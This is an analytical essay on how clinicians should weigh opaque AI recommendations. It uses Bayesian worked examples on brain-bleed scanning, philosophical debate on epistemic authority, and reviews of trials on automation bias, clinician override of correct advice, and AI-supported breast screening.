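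This check can show that the stated reasons are false or don't support the conclusion, but it can't reveal that the patient's race or a colleague's guess influenced the answer, or that the model left out a fact that pointed the other way. It also takes time and knowledge. A specialist who could have written the argument herself is well placed to judge it, but a junior doctor at night may find any competent paragraph convincing. Clinicians should therefore treat the written reasons as claims to verify, and base their trust in the model's unstated judgement on how often it has been right.

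### What can stand in for an explanation

If explanations of individual outputs are unreliable, a doctor needs other ways to tell when to doubt a model. Hospitals and developers can provide four, though each misses some errors.

Validation on similar patients can reveal that a model performs badly in a particular setting. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, including "Were patients like mine studied?", and advises readers to check the place of care, the mix of cases and the results for subgroups. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. However, good results in similar patients can hide failures in rare cases, and they don't show how the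 model will perform after the scanner, the software or the patients change.

Local monitoring can catch such changes, but slowly. Suppose a hospital sees 20 brain bleeds a month, and its model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Expected misses rise from two a month to four. Even a model that still had 90% sensitivity would miss four or more in about 13% of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. Over a year, the difference between 24 and 48 misses would be hard to overlook. Monitoring also depends on someone establishing the correct diagnosis. If radiologists stop looking carefully at scans the model has cleared, the hospital may never learn about some of the misses.

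A confidence score can warn a clinician that a recommendation may be wrong for an individual patient. The score is calibrated if, for example, the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested a model that looks for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on chest x-rays. Doctors were more accurate than the model when its confidence was low, and the model was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure. Letting the model read first and pass its uncertain cases to doctors worked better than relying on either alone. This is good evidence that doctors can benefit from knowing when a model is less reliable, even if they don't know the reason.

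But a confidence score can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong for a minority of patients. A model might give 90% confidence to its readings of 1,000 patients' scans, and be right about 837 of the 900 patients with ordinary anatomy but only 63 of the 100 with unusual anatomy. Its overall accuracy would be 90%, matching its stated confidence, but it would be wrong about more than a third of the smaller group.

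A warning that a patient lies outside the training data could help some of these patients. Software compares the new patient's data with the training data and alerts the doctor if they differ too much. Berz wants interfaces to show this warning next to the main findings behind an estimate and the estimate's range of uncertainty. The warning might catch a child's scan sent to a model trained on adults, or an image from an unfamiliar scanner. It can't catch a difference that isn't in the data, such as a drug that nobody recorded, and it doesn't protect against mistakes about ordinary patients.

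Some dangerous errors can pass nearly all of these checks. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept so many of them alive that the records suggested they were at lower risk than others. Validation on similar records would have confirmed the pattern. The model could have been well calibrated, and asthma was common enough in the data that a warning about unusual patients might not have appeared. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, monitoring would have revealed the problem only after patients had come to harm.

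The researchers preferred a model whose workings they could read, so that they could correct the figure for asthma. This is an advantage over a more accurate but opaque model. But a doctor could also have seen the danger by asking what the score predicted. It estimated the risk of death with the usual treatment, so it couldn't show who would be safe without that treatment.

A clinician can therefore reasonably rely on an unexplained recommendation when the model has been right about similar patients on the same question and nothing suggests that this patient is an exception. How much more she should do depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Berz thinks the lack of a discernible reason may itself create a duty to investigate further when the consequences are grave, but considers reliance ordinarily reasonable if an examination, scan or laboratory test independently supports the output.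 *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque models that act autonomously, but not against every medical model that lacks an explanation. In the stroke case, the radiologist can ask a colleague to look at the scan without knowing why the model flagged it.

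## How much weight should one recommendation receive for one patient?

A doctor may have good reason to rely on a model but still not know how much one output should change her judgement when her own findings conflict with it. According to the review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion carries when it and the physician disagree. The doctor can use probability theory to calculate a figure if she knows roughly how often the model is wrong about patients like hers.

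### Updating a 10% suspicion

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has hit her head arrives at an emergency department with a headache and vomiting. About 2% of the department's head-injury patients have a brain bleed, but after examining her, the doctor estimates her chance at 10%. The doctor has to decide whether to order a CT scan. The hospital has an opaque model that predicts bleeds from a patient's records before any scan, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It predicts that this patient has no bleed.

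Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the output in patients with the condition divided by its probability in patients without it. This model gives "no bleed" for 10% of patients who have a bleed and 90% of those who don't, so the ratio for "no bleed" is 10/90, or 1/9. The doctor's estimate of 10% equals odds of 1/9. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives odds of 1/81, a probability of about 1.2%. If the output had been "bleed", the ratio would have been 9 and the probability would have risen to 50%.

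The calculation assumes that neither the model's 10% miss rate for bleeds nor its false alarm rate depends on whether the patient has the symptoms that worried the doctor.

### When is the risk high enough to scan?

Let B be the net benefit of scanning a patient who has a bleed (not the burden, as in Hand's formula) and H the net harm of scanning one who doesn't, through radiation, delay and cost. If the probability of a bleed is p, the expected benefit of a scan is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

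p > H / (H + B)

If H is 3 and B is 97 on the same scale, the threshold is 3%. The doctor would have scanned the patient at 10%, but at 1.2% she does not.

The estimate of 10% is only a judgement, but it doesn't have to be precise. If she had started at 5%, the result would have been 0.6%, and at 20% it would have been 2.7%, both below the threshold.

With these numbers, the model's output affects the decision only if the doctor's own estimate is between about 0.3% and 22%. Below that range, even a "bleed" output would leave the risk under 3%, and above it, even a "no bleed" output would leave it over 3%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of limits for medical tests. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The paper's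 formulas also include the risks of the test itself, which are close to zero when a model only reads existing records.

A yes-or-no output depends on a hidden threshold, the score at which the developer has set the model to report a bleed. If that threshold is 5%, a patient with a score of 4% gets "no bleed", although a doctor with a 3% threshold would want to scan her. The right threshold also varies between patients. Radiation does more harm to a small child, and if that raised H to 6 and lowered B to 94, a 4% risk would no longer justify a scan. A doctor who can see the score can apply the threshold that suits her patient.

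### The same output from a weaker model

Now suppose the model does worse in patients with these particular findings, perhaps because few of them were in its training data.

| | Errors independent of the findings | Model weaker in such patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio for "no bleed" | 10/90 = 0.11 | 30/80 = 0.375 |
| Probability of a bleed | 1.2% | 4.0% |
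| Decision | Don't scan | Scan |

The model's overall accuracy could be the same in both columns, but the doctor needs to know only whether it is accurate enough in patients like this one to lower her probability from 10% to below 3%. That requires a likelihood ratio under about 0.28. If the specificity in such patients is 80%, the sensitivity has to be at least 78%.

Hospitals may not have enough data to estimate the model's sensitivity precisely in such patients. If a validation study included 20 of them with bleeds and the model caught 14, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The best single estimate is still 70%, so the doctor should scan the patient.

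The overlap between the clues used by the doctor and the model does not explain this weakness, because it has a different effect. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive in patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive in those who tested negative. The doctor's suspicion acts like a positive first test, so overlapping clues would tend to raise the model's sensitivity in this patient's group and lower its specificity, say to 94% and 80%. A "bleed" output would then raise the probability to 34% instead of 50%, but "no bleed" would lower it to 0.8% instead of 1.2%. Agreement adds less information because the model is partly repeating what the doctor already knew, but disagreement can add more because other information in the records outweighed the same worrying findings.

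### When two opinions share their evidence

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a great deal depends on treating two opinions as independent. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the model each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from just one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1% if their evidence is independent.

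That figure collapses if the false alarms coincide. Independent sources would both wrongly flag one healthy patient in 10,000. If one in ten of the doctor's false alarms were also a false alarm from the model, it would happen ten times as often, and two flags would mean a probability of only 33%. If half of them coincided, the probability would be 9%, hardly more than after one flag. (Both figures assume that the two still detect real cases independently.)

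*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that two tests can reasonably be assumed independent only when they rely on different biology, such as an examination for visible organ damage and a PCR test for a germ's genetic material. By this standard, it is much more reasonable to assume independence between a bedside examination and a model that reads scans than between a radiologist and a model that look at the same image.

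Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the model's clues that the human already has. Suppose a doctor is estimating how much blood a patient has lost. She has six equally informative clues and the model has ten. The table shows the expected squared error of each estimate, calculated from their set-up assuming no prior information and scaled so that one clue alone gives 100.

| Doctor's clues that the model also has | Doctor alone | Model alone | Both, shared clues counted twice | Both, each clue counted once |
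|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 of 6 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 7.1 |

If the model has all six of the doctor's clues, she does slightly worse by combining its opinion with her own than by adopting the model's. If it lacks four of them, she does better by combining the two opinions, even though she counts the shared clues twice. The better choice changes when the model has five of her six clues.

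Double counting can also make a weak model harmful. If a model had only two clues and the doctor already knew both, combining its output with her own judgement in this way would raise her error from 16.7 to 18.8. A doctor who knew about the overlap would ignore the model, and her error would stay at 16.7.

Often the clinician won't know how accurate the model is, either. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, find that she can still be sure of gaining from its advice if its output has at least some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. Under their cautious rule, she works out what the model would usually predict given her own view. If its actual prediction differs from that, she shifts her view slightly in the direction of the difference.

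If the errors do tend to go the same way, a guaranteed gain requires that

shared error < minimum signal × share of her estimate's variation that is noise

A more accurate clinician has a smaller right-hand side, so she can tolerate less shared error. Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. These weren't clinical tasks, and the pattern may differ in medicine. In the multicentre study of brain bleeds, none of the misses overlapped.

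### What full deference discards

A doctor who defers fully to the model ignores her own estimate of 10% and starts from the department's base rate of 2%. A "no bleed" result then lowers the probability to about 0.2%. This is the average for all the patients the model clears, but her patient's findings make a bleed more likely. To raise the probability from 2% to 10%, those findings must be about 5.4 times as common in patients with a bleed as in those without. If the model's errors are independent of the findings, 12 in every 1,000 such patients it clears have a bleed, compared with about two in every 1,000 of all the patients it clears.

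The mistake does no harm here, since 0.2% and 1.2% are both below the 3% threshold. But if the findings had been alarming enough to raise the doctor's initial estimate to 30%, the same output would have left a 4.5% risk, and a doctor who deferred fully to the AI would have sent home a patient who needed a scan.

A doctor who defers to the model loses information unless the model has already used the doctor's findings. Even then, a yes-or-no output may not be enough. Patients with alarming findings are likely to be close to the model's cut-off, so those it clears are probably at higher risk than the average cleared patient. A calibrated risk score for the individual patient would avoid this problem.

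Lange warns that a model's statistical success may lead people to assume that it already accounts for their reasons. Doctors can often check by finding out what the inputs were. A model whose only input is the scan has no information about the vomiting. Lange suggests either asking the AI for an updated assessment that includes such a fact or weighing the fact against the AI's conclusion. Asking again is easy with a language model but usually impossible with an imaging classifier.

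### When overriding hurts

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides it in ten. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. The number of correct answers rises to 92 (90 + 6 − 4) if six overrides are right, stays at 90 if five are right, and falls to 86 (90 + 3 − 7) if three are right.

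This is difficult because the model has made only ten errors. If she overrode ten recommendations at random, she could expect to correct one error and create nine, leaving 82 correct answers.

A doctor who is less accurate than the model can still improve on its results by overriding it in some cases. Suppose the model is right in 90 of the 100 cases and she would be right in 80 on her own. They disagree in 22, and of these the model is right in 16 and she is right in six. If she overrode it in all 22, the number of correct decisions would fall from 90 to 80. But suppose that in ten of the 22 she has information the model wasn't given, such as a drug missing from the records, and that these ten include all six in which she is right. If she overrides it only in those ten, the number rises to 92. Her overall accuracy matters less than her accuracy in the cases where she overrides the model.

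Counting correct answers also treats a missed bleed and an unnecessary scan as equally bad. The next table uses the earlier values of 97 for the benefit of scanning a patient with a bleed and 3 for the harm of scanning a patient without one.

| Ten overrides | Right | Wrong | Correct answers out of 100 | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning despite "no bleed" | 6 | 4 | 92 | +570 |
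| Scanning despite "no bleed" | 3 | 7 | 86 | +270 |
| Not scanning despite "bleed" | 6 | 4 | 92 | −370 |
| Not scanning despite "bleed" | 3 | 7 | 86 | −670 |

If a doctor scans ten patients the model cleared and finds three bleeds, she makes the combined record of doctor and model less accurate but does much more good than harm. If she dismisses ten of the model's flags and is right about six, she makes that record more accurate but misses four bleeds. An override is worthwhile only if her chance of being right is above 3% when she orders a scan against the model's advice, and above 97% when she cancels one.

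### Should an authority's view replace your own reasons?

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about human experts. Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that when you recognise someone as an authority, their belief gives you a reason that replaces your other reasons on the question. This is called preemption. You still have your old reasons, but you no longer weigh them, just as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without considering how late she is. If the authority had believed something else, you would have had the same reason to believe that.

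Zagzebski adapted the idea, and the main argument for it, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, and you form your own opinion in each case but give the authority's view extra weight. Your error rate falls to match the authority's in cases where this leads you to adopt its view, but stays as high as before where you still disagree. You would therefore do better by always following the authority.

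Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes experiments that Zagzebski cites in support. A light flashes green 75% of the time, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they would be right in only 62.5% of trials if their guesses were unrelated to the flashes.

Lackey replies that you could always follow an authority without discarding your own reasons, by giving its view enough weight to outweigh them every time. She adds that some policies would do better than the rats', such as following the authority unless you know or are certain that it is wrong, or its claim is highly doubtful.

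The arithmetic of overrides only partly supports her. Overriding an authority when you *know* it is wrong can't fail. Overriding it when you feel certain, or when its claim seems doubtful, helps only if those feelings coincide with its errors often enough. But the arithmetic also shows a gap in Raz's argument, which assumes that you are no more accurate than usual in the cases where you override. The doctor in the example was right in six of 22 disagreements overall, but in six of the ten where she had extra information. Raz excludes such cases by assuming that there is "no other relevant information available", but a doctor who has just examined the patient usually has some.

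Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* offers a better argument for replacement. A pupil, Sara, learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Einstein has almost certainly considered the everyday experiences that make this seem absurd to her. If she departs from his judgement because of them, she either counts the same evidence twice or weighs it less skilfully than he did. In the blood-loss example, the doctor whose six clues were all among the model's ten is in the same position as Sara.

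Grundmann's argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different conclusions. Grundmann regards exceptions as unusual when a layperson consults an expert. They are much more common when a doctor consults a model, because the doctor can see, touch and question the patient. Since Grundmann accepts that an expert's view doesn't replace evidence the expert never considered, he and Lackey should agree that the head-injury patient's doctor may use findings the model lacked. They disagree about findings that both the doctor and the model have.

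Replacing your own reasons with an authority's judgement also has odd results when the authority agrees with you. Jäger raises this problem in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose the doctor puts the chance of a bleed at 40% and the model, which doesn't have her findings, flags one. Given the 2% base rate, a flag implies a probability of about 16%. If she replaced her own reasons with the flag, her estimate would fall from 40% to about 16% because the model had agreed with her. Combining the flag with her own findings raises it to 86%.

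The two sides also handle absurd advice differently. Zagzebski's example is a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says you may stop regarding the physician as an authority, but Lackey objects that this means weighing the advice against what you already know, which preemption was supposed to rule out. Grundmann agrees that replaced reasons can't justify this, and thinks you need grounds from outside the expert's specialist knowledge, such as other experts disagreeing. A doctor whose model recommends 1,000 times the usual dose might have such grounds if she notices that someone entered the patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms.

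In an earlier paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argued against both always adding an authority's reasons to your own and always replacing your own with them. This view fits the arithmetic better than either rule, because the right weight for your own findings depends on how many of them the source has already used.

### Can a model be an authority or an adviser?

Applying these theories to AI raises the question of whether software can be an authority. Kerasidou and Kerasidou say it cannot, at least while machine learning offers medicine correlations instead of causes. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think AI could be a source of authority without being an expert in the full human sense, and that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not be mutually exclusive. Lange allows that some systems qualify because of their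 demonstrated reliability, but expects few current ones to easily meet the requirements of sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice when an exception applies.

Lange also thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with people. A consultant faced with a question beyond her expertise may hesitate or contradict herself, but a model can give a wrong answer without any such sign. And if a doctor sets aside her own reasons and follows an unexplained output, she has no other medical reasons to replace them.

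Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh, as jurors weigh the testimony of expert witnesses. She values advisers partly because they can explain their views and answer questions, so an opaque model is a poor adviser in that respect. Her example is an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer purely because a trusted colleague said so. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer a challenge to it. A doctor who passes on an opaque model's diagnosis without checking anything else is in much the same position. This is a good reason for the doctor to look at the scan and the test results before speaking to the patient, but it doesn't reduce the weight of the output as evidence, because a likelihood ratio of 9 is the same whether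 or not the source can explain its conclusion.

### The facts that favour each posture

Confirmatory use makes sense when no output could change the right decision, either because the doctor's estimate is below 0.3% or above 22%, or because the model is so unreliable in such patients that its likelihood ratios are close to 1. Between those thresholds, a doctor who uses a reliable model this way ignores information that should sometimes change her decision.

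Weighing the recommendation is best when the clinician has findings that the model lacks and the hospital knows roughly how the model performs in patients with those findings. It is particularly valuable when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because a small change in probability can then cross the decision threshold. Its main weakness is that clinicians may do it badly.

The case for following the model by default is stronger when it has nearly all the information the doctor has and is clearly more accurate than she is. A record of her past overrides would help test this. If they usually did more good than harm when she based them on a specific fact the model lacked, but not when she based them on general unease, she should follow the model unless she can name such a fact.

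A doctor would be justified in deferring fully to a recommendation only if the model had used everything the doctor knew, its cut-off suited this patient's balance of benefit and harm, and no identifiable kind of override did more good than harm. Even a model that normally met these conditions could be given the wrong patient's records, and a doctor who noticed would have an excellent reason to override it.

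## What happens when clinicians use AI advice in practice?

The head-injury calculation assumes that the doctor gives the model's output the weight it deserves. Researchers have tested how close real clinicians come to this by giving them AI advice and recording what they do. Clinicians can accept bad advice or reject good advice, and a study that measures only one of these mistakes can make the same people look gullible or stubborn, depending on which one it measures. How far clinicians should defer also depends on whether they do better with a model than the model does alone, and whether their patients are better off.

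### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known measurement of it in radiology, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

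Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The danger in an ordinary clinic is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those from products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Part of the drop also comes from losing whatever help the correct suggestions gave. The weakness is not specific to AI advice. In another experiment that the review cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

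Later trials studied advice from language models and whether training protects doctors from errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model if they chose. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. Only half the cases had planted errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice the 12-point average. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

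*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested a remedy. Seventy-two trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Errors in half the cases make this an extreme test, but it shows clearly whether a warning works. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

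The researchers see this as a way to preserve clinical judgement, but the traffic light is also a second opinion from three other models. The doctors may have examined the advice more carefully, or they may have started trusting a better source instead. Both would help the patient in these cases, but trusting the traffic light would fail whenever all the models made the same mistake.

AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is worrying because a reader has no prompt to question when the AI misses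 a cancer.

AI can also change how readily readers suspect disease in general. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, they found 284 cancers instead of 307 and correctly cleared 326 healthy women instead of 255, so they missed 23 more cancers but avoided 71 false alarms. The AI's settings matched how radiologists perform in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it may have moved these readers closer to their usual reluctance to recall women. In this set of patients, the AI did net harm if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which it surely is.

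The one comparable finding from live care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes in a randomised trial, and a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of those who had received the chatbot's help from the notes of those who hadn't. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but a tool that had so little effect on their decisions can't have improved those decisions much either.

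### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians also give good models too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to interpret chest x-rays, some with a model's predictions and some without. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, the model was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating abnormal x-rays from normal ones, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists moved less towards the model's prediction than its accuracy justified.

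The effect varied around this average. Assistance helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, but radiologists performed worse with assistance when the model was uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose laboratory worked on the study, therefore proposes showing AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in the same people. Ninety-seven clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France, diagnosed complex written cases. Fifty-three answered on their own first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

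The clinicians lost far more correct diagnoses by rejecting good advice from GPT-5 than by accepting bad advice. In 178 instances, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the risk from a wrong suggestion was probably somewhat higher than one in 69.

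*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found similar resistance. Physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it 35.4% to 47.2% of the time with AI help, depending on the physician.

Radiologists followed bad suggestions about mammograms, while kidney specialists ignored good ones. One difference is that the kidney specialists had already committed to an answer, whereas the radiologists rated each image with the suggestion in front of them. The kidney specialists also received mostly good advice, so they had fewer chances to be misled.

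Committing to an answer before seeing AI advice doesn't guarantee a careful answer. Clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw GPT-5's suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI, although the groups had similar backgrounds. The gap may be partly chance, but people who know help is coming may also put less effort into their first attempt.

### Clinicians with a model against the model alone

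*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known trial in which fifty physicians worked through complex written cases using their normal resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In the same year, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

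Later trials have found larger gains for clinicians but haven't reversed the ranking. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared a workflow in which the AI gave the first opinion with one in which it gave the second. The table shows its results next to those for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Trial | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with the model | Model alone | Share of the model's lead that clinicians gained |
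|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, general medicine | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| AI as first or second opinion | 75% | 85% or 82% | 90% | 67% or 47% |
| GPT-5, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

In the two newer trials, clinicians using AI advice closed roughly half or more of the gap between unaided clinicians' scores and the model's higher scores. On average, they would still have scored higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

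Physicians' training and the other resources available to them may explain some of the variation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians trained in AI. Bentegeac and colleagues report that those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%, a much bigger gain than in the GPT-4 trial. In the kidney trial, the group without AI had no other resources to consult, which probably made the AI look more useful. The 2026 meta-analyses that Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI Consilium* also find that language models help clinicians on average, but that the effects vary widely and the risk of bias is substantial.

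BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025) reports that physicians using a chatbot also made better treatment decisions for hypothetical patients than those using conventional resources, but spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Reviewers saw a potential for mild or moderate harm in 3.7% of physicians' responses with the chatbot and 5.3% without it. The figures for severe harm were nearly identical.

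These results are the best evidence for full deference, at least on written cases. But a written case gives the clinician and the model the same facts, already selected and organised around one diagnosis, so nobody has to notice that a patient is confused or decide which question to ask next. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when tasks were more realistic and clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now out of date, so the 33% understates what current ones can do, but the effect of realism is still a reason not to assume that an advantage on written cases will carry over to real patients.

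*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a setting closer to practice, in which physicians received AI suggestions during a spoken consultation, while they were still gathering information. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, but the researchers also saw signs of over-reliance.

### What a formula can recover

A doctor's opinion may add useful information even when the model is more accurate than the doctor. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,133 written cases, 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and lists from five language models.

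The formula for combining the lists gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for how accurate that source had been on other cases. If a doctor lists migraine then meningitis, a model lists meningitis then tension headache, and both have a weight of one, meningitis ranks first with 1.5 points. Migraine gets one point and tension headache gets half a point.

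One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The combination helped because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, its five suggestions omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. Wrong answers were spread across thousands of possible diseases, so when the physician and model agreed, they were usually right. Two models were more likely to make the same mistake than a physician and a model were, so a second model is a poorer check on the first than a physician is.

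This supports weighing AI advice rather than fully deferring to it, with two qualifications. First, no physician in the study saw a model's answer, because the formula combined the answers. When clinicians weigh the advice themselves, as in the kidney trial, they can lose much of the benefit. Second, the models date from 2023 and early 2024. Adding a physician improved results least for the best model, so a physician probably adds less to today's much stronger models, at least when both see the same text.

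### Deferring on one step in Swedish breast screening

In the largest trial in live care, the Swedish MASAI trial, clinicians did not have to weigh every AI recommendation. The AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, while the radiologists chose whom to recall for further tests.

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues tested an alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. Under the protocol, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk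 unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The design therefore combined different degrees of reliance. Radiologists deferred fully to the score on the number of readers, which it alone determined. The instruction about the top 1% was a form of presumptive deference, and for everyone else the radiologists weighed the score along with what they saw. They knew the score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to influence them, expecting a low score to make them less likely to raise false alarms and a high score to make them less likely to miss cancers.

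Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The counts in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same women. Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

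| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that radiologists can safely leave this particular decision to the AI.

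The trial is weaker evidence that patients live longer or better. The interval cancer rates work out to about 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. But if 76 women had their cancers found sooner and only 11 fewer had an interval cancer, most of the other 65 had a cancer that the next screening round would have caught or that might never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were invasive, which makes earlier detection of dangerous disease more plausible, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

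Radiologists often overrode the AI. In the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 mammograms in the extra-high-risk group. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the AI's flag was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301 (61%). Judging those overrides would require knowing how many of the 301 had cancer. Recalling all 301 would have raised total recalls in the AI group by about a third.

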